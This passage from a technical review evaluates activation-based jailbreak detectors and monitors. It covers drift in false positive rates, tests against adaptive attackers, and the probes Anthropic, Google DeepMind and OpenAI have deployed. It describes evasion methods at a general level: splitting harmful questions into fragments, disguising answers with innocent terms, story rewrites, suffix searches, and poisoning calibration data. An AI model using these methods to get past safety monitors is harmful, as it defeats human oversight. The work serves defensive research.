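### When to refit a baseline

An operator should refit when the false positive rate has moved too far from its target, and a small change in the scores can be enough. Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ when the operator sets the threshold T, and that these later become μ₁ and σ₁. The false positive rate is then multiplied by

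G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. Solving for G = 2 gives the change that doubles the rate.

| Original false positive rate | Rise in the mean that doubles it | Rise in the standard deviation that doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 standard deviations | 28% |
| 1% | 0.27 standard deviations | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.21 standard deviations | 7% |
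| 0.05% | 0.20 standard deviations | 6% |

Strict thresholds are thus the most fragile, and the low attack rate forces operators to use strict thresholds.

Shire and Kim tested this formula as a warning system. After an update, they ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and recommended action if G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. Over 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this rule detected 92% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It gave no warning in 90% of the other cases. Their thresholds were set for a 1% false positive rate. At 0.05%, the normal curve may fit poorly, as it did for LatentBiopsy's angles. Counting false alarms directly avoids assuming a normal curve, but an operator would need about 20,000 stored prompts to expect ten false alarms.

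Resetting the threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine of the main tests where the researchers tried it. It didn't always restore detection. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. The prompts must also be trustworthy, because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores. Ten high-scoring harmful prompts among them can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In the experiments, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

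Stored prompts reveal changes in the model but not in what users ask, which an operator can track by watching the flag rate. In the example above, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags about 1% of all traffic. Attacks alone would raise this to 2% only if there were over 11,000 more of them per million requests. A new kind of harmless use is more likely, but the operator can confirm the cause only by checking a sample of the flagged requests.

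### Months of changing traffic

The closest thing to a long-term test is of a detector that reads text. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) mainly asked whether a detector trained on one month of prompts would still work nine months later. They combined 19,650 harmless prompts that people sent to a public chatbot in 2023 with 3,900 jailbreaks, most of them sampled according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website at the time.

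The share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the nine months. Piet and colleagues tracked the false positive rate in 28-day windows and described both error rates as relatively low throughout, though not necessarily low enough for deployment. When they retrained the detector each week on its own classifications, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with about 4% without retraining. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, and the researchers expect retraining to fail against a completely new technique.

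A text detector has an easier task in one respect, because updating the monitored model doesn't change the detector's inputs. The prompts also date from 2023, before many users gave models long documents or had them run tools. No published study appears to have tracked the false positive rate of a routing, attention or activation detector through months of real traffic and model updates.

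## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

Piet and colleagues expected weekly retraining to fail against a completely new jailbreak technique, and people who know about a detector have good reason to look for such a technique. Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks made without considering the detector. These rates are also averages over a collection of attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works.

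Suppose a detector catches 95% of a fixed set of jailbreaks. If an attacker tries the same request 20 times, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one succeeds in evading it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from the failures could do better. The failures would also raise about 19 alarms, which might be enough for the operator to identify the account, unless the attacker can practise where the operator doesn't see the alarms.

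*MechAudit-40* (2026) reports a high detection rate for unfamiliar attacks with a false positive rate below 1%, but states that it assumes attackers don't adapt. In a 2025 post on classifiers that save compute by reusing a model's activations, Anthropic advised testing them against adaptive attackers before trusting the results.

### Four levels of knowledge

What an attacker can rehearse against depends on what they have.

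| Attacker | Can rehearse against | Operator can see the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | the model's refusals | usually |
| Sees only which requests are blocked | the deployed system | yes |
| Holds a similar open model | a stand-in model and detector | no |
| Holds the model and the detector | exact copies | no |

Operators have some control over how much attackers learn about a detector. If the system logs alarms silently instead of blocking requests, an attacker at the second level learns nothing from it, but the harmful answer also gets through. Publishing a detector gives attackers more information. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that the most widely used guard models are free to download, so an attacker can get an exact copy. A detector that reads the activations of a closed model is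 harder to copy, but Aremu and colleagues follow the cryptographic principle that security should depend on a secret key rather than a secret method, because methods tend to become known.

At the second level, detectors have performed fairly well in their developers' own tests. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a defence that examines text, limited one automated attacker to a 4% success rate over 100 harmful goals, although stronger attackers found weaknesses. *SelfGrader* (2026), which uses a model's scores for particular next tokens, remained stable against three attackers that used its feedback.

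### Why good detection results deserve suspicion

Older research on image classifiers gives a more general reason for caution. An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Classifiers that resist such changes are very hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect the altered images instead, which seemed easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the two tasks are closely linked.

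The detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Given such a detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2, with no higher error rate. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an image the detector accepts and uses the detector's label for that image.

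If ε = 4 and an attacker has altered a photo of a cat by a distance of 2, the search covers every image within 2 of the altered photo. The original is among these, so the search must find at least one image that the detector accepts. Every image it covers is within 2 + 2 = 4 of the original, where the detector either outputs "cat" or rejects, so any image it finds will be labelled correctly. A similar argument in coding theory shows that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

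The proof assumes that distance is a true metric, which means, among other things, that it is the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It also assumes that the attacker stays within ε and that the original input's correct label is still correct for every altered version. The search may need an impractical amount of computation. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

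He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The reported results of 12 of them implied that classifiers could be far more robust than the best then known. For example, one detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes for which the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. Some had tried adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak. One detector for handwritten digits appeared to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would have let an attacker replace one digit with another.

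The theorem doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because there is no suitable distance between prompts. Counting changed words gives a metric, but "How to create a bomb" and "How to create a chair", one of RouteScan's pairs, differ by one word and a detector should flag only the first, so no detector could be robust even to one-word changes. A translated request may also have no words in common with the original, though it asks for the same thing. Allowing the attacker only to add text doesn't help, because a metric must give the same distance in both directions, and added text can't be removed again under that rule. Tramèr describes a similar obstacle for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch, since the usual measure of a patch's size isn't a metric either.

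So there is no proof that detecting jailbreaks is as hard as making a model that resists them. The practical lesson from the 14 detectors still applies, though. JBShield, a recent jailbreak detector that reads activations, had perfect results in some tests, but up to 53% of attacks succeeded once Derya and Sunar took the detector into account.

### A fingerprint of 15 numbers

Derya and Sunar then designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the distance-based detector that needs no jailbreaks for calibration. It checks how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction in several places at once. Using 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, they computed a refusal direction r at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B. For each of those layers and each of the prompt's last five tokens, RTV computes the cosine similarity between r and the activation h:

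F = r·h / (‖r‖ ‖h‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Computing it for five tokens at each of three layers gives 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. RTV's score is the smaller of two Mahalanobis distances, one from this fingerprint to the average for harmless prompts and the other to the average for harmful prompts.

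A prompt at distances of 2.5 and 9 scores 2.5, while one at distances of 7 and 8 scores 7. With a threshold of 4.7, about the value Derya and Sunar used, RTV flags only the second prompt, because it resembles neither group. Most plainly harmful requests pass, so the model itself has to refuse them. Using only 15 numbers also makes the covariance matrix much easier to estimate. Detection was good with twenty prompts of each kind, but not with ten.

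RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 attacks designed to get past JBShield. It caught all of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, and 81% at a 1% false positive rate. At the 5% threshold, it flagged seven of 100 harmless test prompts and three of 100 plainly harmful ones. Layer 18 alone would have caught 98% of the attacks, so the other two layers added little here. They could matter more against an attacker trying to evade RTV.

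Derya and Sunar tested this with attackers who knew the fingerprint, the calibration data and the threshold. They tried two versions of the attack on 100 requests each, and the better one succeeded 7% of the time. With so few requests, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%. The average attempt took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

That average mostly reflects failed attempts, many of which ran to the 600-step limit. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times as many as the attack on JBShield. But when the steps in failed attempts are included, the attack took about 7,350 steps per success, about 100 times the roughly 74 needed against JBShield.

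### Whether evasion conflicts with suppressing refusal

To get an answer without being detected, an attack has to suppress refusal and also give the prompt a harmless fingerprint. Derya and Sunar argue that RTV is resistant because these aims conflict, so an attack usually can't achieve both. They argue that the 7% were requests whose activations were already close to those of harmless prompts.

This is less convincing than it sounds, because harmless prompts don't lead to refusal either. In Derya and Sunar's measurements at layer 18, harmless prompts have positive similarity to the direction, and plainly harmful ones, which the model normally refuses, have negative similarity. Moving a harmful prompt away from the values typical of refused prompts should therefore move it towards those of harmless ones, so the two aims seem compatible along this direction. Potraghloo and colleagues' experiment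 with fewer experts also suggests this, since the activations of harmful requests moved towards the harmless side as the model became more willing to answer.

The attack outcomes don't clearly show a conflict between evading RTV and suppressing refusal either. The attackers overcame refusal about 95% of the time, so evading RTV was the harder part. But every prompt that evaded RTV also got a harmful answer. If the two goals conflicted, at least a few of those prompts should have been refused, although with so few evasions this is weak evidence. A better test would include attempts to match the harmless fingerprint without jailbreaking the model. If those mostly failed too, matching the fingerprint would be difficult in itself.

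Derya and Sunar also suggest that a change at one layer gives an attacker little control over later layers, and their measurements support this better. The attacks on JBShield had similarities near zero at layer 18, but by layer 32 the model's processing had moved them towards the values of harmful prompts. The similarities for harmless and plainly harmful prompts were more consistent from layer to layer. If this is what makes evasion hard, it is a good reason to monitor several layers.

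The test also covers only one model, and all the informed attackers used automated suffix searches. RTV missed many of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks and 28% of AutoDAN's, though neither program was designed to evade it. Those misses aren't directly comparable with the 7%, because a prompt that escapes detection may still be refused. But they suggest that an attacker who combined fluent prose with knowledge of RTV could do considerably better than 7%, and nobody has tested this.

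RTV also hasn't been tested against attackers who can alter the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which such attackers evaded detectors that measure Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. This kind of attack matters less for a hosted service, whose users can only send text, than for a model that people run themselves.

RTV's designers also designed the attacks on it. JBShield's developers had likewise tested an attack adapted to their detector, and reported that the attack never succeeded. RTV's tests were more thorough, but independent attackers may still find better attacks.

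### Activations compared with text

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, claims that activation monitors resist attackers better than text classifiers do at every level of access. It also reports that the two make unrelated errors, which is a good reason to use both.

Aremu and colleagues' more recent test contradicts the broader claim. They set each detector to a 1% false positive rate and attacked Qwen2.5-7B with AutoDAN, first ignoring the detector and then tuning the attack against a stand-in for it. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers that each detector missed.

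| Detector | What it reads | Attacker ignores it | Attacker has a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | text | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 88 | 79 |
| Ordinary probe | activations | 75 | 93 |
| Activation watermark | activations, with a secret key | 68 | 37 |

The ordinary probe did better than both text guards when the attacker ignored it, but worse than both when the attacker had a stand-in for the probe. Aremu and colleagues attribute the worse result to independently trained probes learning much the same direction, so that a prompt that fools one tends to fool another.

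The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, however, because the stand-in for both text guards was a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, even though attackers can download the actual guards. Any prompt that got past an exact copy of a guard would also get past the guard itself. The test is therefore poor evidence that text guards are safer, but good evidence that an ordinary probe offers little protection once an attacker can train a similar one. Training a similar probe is harder when the provider keeps the model's weights private.

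The watermark in the last row is Aremu and colleagues' own method. They use a secret key to choose a random direction, then fine-tune the model so that its activations align with that direction when it writes a harmful answer. The detector measures the alignment over the whole answer. An attacker can build a watermarked model too, but with a different key. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so learning to avoid one should help little with avoiding another. On average, 37% of prompts that evaded one key also evaded another, with a range of 24% to 59%. Practicing against four keys at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four, and six of those evaded a fifth key.

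The 37% figure overstates the watermark's security, because an attacker doesn't have to use a stand-in. The version of AutoDAN that didn't account for the detector evaded the watermark 68% of the time, which is a better guide to the worst case among these tests. That is still well below the 88% to 93% for the other detectors, but the watermark also lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points. Aremu and colleagues didn't test attackers who could query the deployed detector, which would be possible if an operator visibly blocked flagged answers.

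Other recent tests of probes give mixed results. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe for a Llama model caught all attacks of two adaptive kinds. But it caught only 65% of attacks chosen for their low probe scores, even though the attacker had just 21 candidates to choose from, and 30% of these attacks succeeded. It stopped every attack of another kind, but also every harmless input of the same form, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. A probe for a Mistral model caught none of the adaptive attacks.

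### Attention and routing under attack

Informed attackers have also been tested against detectors that read attention, and some got past Attention Tracker on two benchmarks. *BASIS* uses one attention probe to decide whether a text contains an injection and another to predict whether the injection will succeed, and it refuses only if both are positive. Its developers gave attackers access to the probes' scores. Three of the four attacks never succeeded. In the fourth, BASIS caught 73% of the injections that would have worked, compared with 94% for ordinary injections. The share of all attempts that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 24%.

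Much of that rise came from stronger injections. Without BASIS, 90% of the informed injections would have worked, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones. The share of working injections that BASIS missed rose less, from 6% to 27%. The test used one model, one task and 50 samples per attack. Requiring both probes to agree cuts unnecessary refusals, but it means an attacker needs to fool only one of them.

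Attackers can influence routing too, since *SEAL* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts can subvert a model's selection of experts. No one, including Lv and colleagues, seems to have published a test of a routing detector against attackers who know about it.

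## Activation-based detectors in deployed systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each put detectors that read activations into widely used products. The two documented in most detail, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are probes trained on labelled examples of harm. Neither is an anomaly detector or reads expert routing. They are good evidence that activations contain usable information about harm and that it is practical for a provider to read them on all its traffic, but they are not evidence that attacks make a model's processing look unusual.

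Anthropic's probe covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it should let through even a sophisticated jailbreak that only gets the model to write insults.

### From text classifiers to a probe

Anthropic calls its safeguards Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training data from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what its Claude models may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and both read only text.

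*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways attackers got around this pair. Some split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, for example as functions scattered through a program, and told the model to reassemble the question and answer it. Others had the model disguise its answer by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", a substitution that a classifier cannot decode if it sees only the answer.

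These tricks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers were not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair. To save compute, they first put a smaller text classifier in front of it, and then replaced that smaller classifier with a probe.

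### How the probe scores an exchange

At each token, the probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector ψ and computes a score:

z = W·ψ + b

W and b are numbers learned in training, and a positive score means the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful is above 50%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, computing the score takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

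Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the probe averages the last 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each, the average is −1.4 and the probe doesn't raise an alarm. Sixteen consecutive scores of 2 would raise an alarm. A window of about 16 tokens worked best in tests, and much longer or shorter windows did worse.

In use, the probe replaces this average with an exponential moving average, where α is between 0 and 1:

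z̄ₜ = α·zₜ + (1 − α)·z̄ₜ₋₁

This gives the most weight to recent tokens, and the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Training the probe is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token so that it can stop an answer partway through. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it about a 50% probability of being harmful.

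Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error by how suspicious the probe finds it:

loss = Σ wₜ·errorₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s. The error is cross-entropy, which is ln(1 + exp(−z̄)) if the exchange is harmful and ln(1 + exp(z̄)) if it is harmless. For an exchange with only three smoothed scores, −4, 0 and 4, the weights are 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.982.

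| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with suspicion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.58 | 3.96 |

The loss barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the innocent beginning of a harmful exchange, but it heavily penalizes a single high score in a harmless one. This matches deployment, where one alarm is enough to block the rest of an answer.

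Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read every layer, and more succeeded against every version that read fewer.

### Combining the probe with a second classifier

These results come from about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people hired to attack the system. The classifiers' training data included no exchanges from these red-teamers. With every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly as many as the larger, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, even after some harmful content had appeared, so the reported attack success rates may be too low.

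The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifier did, though Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for this. One would expect this kind of error if the probe relied partly on topic.

The probe and the larger text classifier also ranked attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, which makes them a more useful pair. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the text classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

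z(final) = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the probe gives it 4 instead, the combined score is 0.85. With an illustrative threshold of zero, the system would pass the first exchange and block the second, even though the classifier scored both as harmless. The system can therefore block a harmless scientific question if the probe mistakenly gives it a high enough score.

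The exact weights given to the probe and the text classifier probably matter little. On the red-team exchanges, equal weights did almost as well as the best weights the researchers tried.

### What the production figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They call the test a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real requests but its decisions don't take effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The second stage cleared over 99% of those requests, so the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

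The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system would refuse. Anthropic's summary of the work calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate, but the paper does not say how many of the flagged requests were harmless. The two rates are related by

flag rate = t·q + f·(1 − q)

where q is again the share of requests that are attacks, t the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate. If every flag was a mistake, f is about 0.05%. If half the flags were correct, it is about 0.025%. The flag rate thus puts a ceiling on the false positive rate, and a low ceiling is a real achievement. It reveals nothing about t, because a detector that missed every attack could have the same flag rate.

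An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose that 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and that all 500 flags per million fall on them. The system would flag 5% of those requests, and a scientist who asked 20 such questions a day would get about one refusal a day. These shares are invented, but they show why an operator should measure false alarms separately for the professions most likely to trigger them.

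The next table compares the four systems the researchers tested. Cost is relative to the original pair of classifiers, and a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
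| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's published figure of 0.38%. But the 0.38% was a rise in refusals measured in an earlier study, and Anthropic reported at the time that it was not statistically significant. The table allows a better comparison: the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, and both systems that used an exchange classifier without a probe refused less than the one with a probe. These measurements cover different periods and different Claude models, so small differences mean little, but nothing in them suggests that adding the probe reduced refusals.

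The compute saving is much clearer. The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two text classifiers and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues repeat the 0.05% figure and the fortyfold saving in the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

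### Red-teaming Anthropic's system

To test the system against determined attackers, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that produced passing answers to six or more questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

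Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no jailbreak that succeeded on all eight questions.

This is a strong result in absolute terms, but it is weak evidence that the final system is harder to break than its predecessors. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the original system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. (Both calculations treat discoveries as independent.) The campaigns also differed, because before testing the last two systems the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions to practise on.

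The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Participants in the bounty programme had failed to find one for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme then found several, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools. The published results do not rule out the same outcome for the system with the probe.

The campaign also didn't test the probe against an attacker who had a copy of it. Participants could submit prompts to the guarded model and see the results, but they couldn't test attacks privately first. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. That may be true of attackers who can only send text to a closed model, but the ordinary probe in Aremu and colleagues' test missed most attacks once the attacker had trained a similar probe.

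During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could jailbreak the system through bugs in the surrounding software, without any insight into the classifiers. Even a detector with an excellent AUROC gives no protection against requests that never reach it. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole system end to end.

### Why long prompts break a simple probe

Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained them on the activations that prompts produce in one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these check only the input, so they can't detect an answer that turns harmful as the model writes it.

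The simplest design scores every token and takes the mean over the whole prompt:

score = (1/n)·Σ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j, n is the number of tokens and w is learned. The mean probe works tolerably well for short prompts. But suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens whose other tokens each score −1. The mean is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 the prompt would score without the request. When the researchers hid attacks in collections of code, the mean probe missed 99% of them.

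A second design uses the moving average from Anthropic's system, with α = 0.5, and scores each prompt by the highest value the average reaches. Four consecutive tokens that each score 5 would raise the average from −1 to 4.6, however long the rest of the prompt is. The probe therefore missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens also has 900,000 places where a few innocent words could raise the average enough to cause a false positive. The false positive rate was 1.0% on ordinary short prompts and 13.6% on ordinary long ones.

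The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for most of their later tests also takes a maximum, but over windows of ten tokens, and it learns which tokens in a window to trust. A small network first turns each activation into a shorter vector y. The score of a window is then

window score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

with both sums over its ten tokens. The learned vector v gives each token a score and q gives it a weight. If nine tokens score −1 with a weight of 1 and the tenth scores 5 with a weight of 9, the window scores (−9 + 45)/18 = 2, whereas their plain average would be −0.4. The probe uses ten such pairs of q and v.

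When the researchers trained a probe on long prompts instead, it made slightly fewer errors overall, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory. The window design gets most of the benefit of long-prompt training while using only short training prompts.

### Errors on nine kinds of prompt

Kramár and colleagues tested all the designs on nine sets of prompts, none of which shared a prompt with the training data. The hard negatives are harmless questions about security, such as how a famous breach happened. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash simply prompted to classify the input. All figures are percentages.

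| Prompts | Mean | Moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, flagged: ordinary short | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless, flagged: ordinary long | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Harmless, flagged: hard negatives | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Harmless, flagged: multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20 | 75.41 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Attacks, missed: short | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
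| Attacks, missed: long | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks, missed: multi-turn | 63.32 | 5.41 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Attacks, missed: existing jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks, missed: automated red-teaming | 47.56 | 14.15 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The selected probe compares well with a full language model and costs a tiny fraction as much to run. On its own, it would be a poor detector for a general service because its 0.7% false positive rate would produce 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary short prompts.

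The probe's 11.48% on multi-turn hard negatives is also rather uncertain. Every percentage in that row corresponds to a whole number out of 61, so the test seems to have used only 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 22%.

The most informative result for jailbreak detection is the gap between the last two rows, where the probe missed 2.41% of existing jailbreaks but 42.46% of attacks from automated red-teaming. The existing jailbreaks apply published tricks, such as adding a suffix, to known harmful prompts, so most of the original wording presumably survives. For the automated attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story. A language model then checked that the answer was still harmful, so the rewriting hadn't made the requests harmless.

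Even these attacks were mild, since each was a single rewrite made without feedback from the probe, though the researchers call the set adaptive. They had tried an attacker that learned from up to ten rounds of feedback, but it did no better than one that repeated the first round ten times. A patient person might do much better than either.

### Choosing which errors to accept

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation prompts to minimise a weighted error:

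weighted error = Σ w·error rate / Σ w

The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The first is large because attacks are rare. The last is small because it reflects a judgement that occasionally flagging a security question is acceptable, though a security professional who asks such questions all day might disagree.

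In an earlier version of the study, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the same probe design flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, and 2.01% of hard negatives instead of 6.71%. But it missed 69.61% of the automated attacks, so either kind of error rate would be misleading on its own.

The published weighted errors are 2.64% for the selected probe, 6.18% for the mean, 8.63% for the moving average and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures follow from the error rates above if missed attacks have a weight of 2, but the stated weight is 5. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2%, 12.3%, 8.5% and 3.1%, respectively. The selected probe would still beat the two simpler designs, but the mean would fall behind the moving average.

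### Using a language model for doubtful cases

To reduce errors further, Kramár and colleagues combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to Gemini, whose classification is final.

The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also did better than Flash alone. The uncertainty intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

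Anthropic's cascade always runs the second classifier before it blocks anything, whereas Kramár and colleagues' design treats a sufficiently high probe score as final. This saves compute, but the second stage can't correct false alarms that the probe scores highly. In both designs, attacks that the probe scores low never reach the second stage. The story-like attacks are a particular concern because the probe missed twice as many of them as Flash did.

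All these figures come from research tests. Kramár and colleagues do not fully describe the probes that run in Gemini itself, so the figures should not be read as error rates on real traffic.

### Activation classifiers at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers to its larger models, Sol and Terra, but not to the cheaper Luna, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the answer resumes.

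A false alarm in the first stage therefore causes only a short pause for the user. TrajGuard works similarly. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

OpenAI also uses activations for a simpler task, sorting conversations by topic. Fast classifiers, only some of which read activations, decide whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the message, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's safety policy decides whether to block the answer. The fast classifiers are meant to respond to topic, which would be a fault in a detector that made the final judgment about harm.

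In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These figures don't show how much the activation classifiers contributed, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate with them. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also says the safeguards can hinder harmless users, who may retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

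OpenAI tested the safeguards with an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of processor time. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attacker's success rate was 10.0%, which OpenAI reduced to zero with further changes.

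That last figure applies to one known attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked through long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

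These results aren't comparable with those of Anthropic's bounty programme, which look much better. UK AISI's testers could read the exact policy, the reasoning of the language model that applied it and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, which an ordinary attacker could not. They were also attacking a system that covers cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests are especially hard to tell apart. The fairest reading is that capable testers with good feedback can still get past a deployed system that includes activation classifiers.

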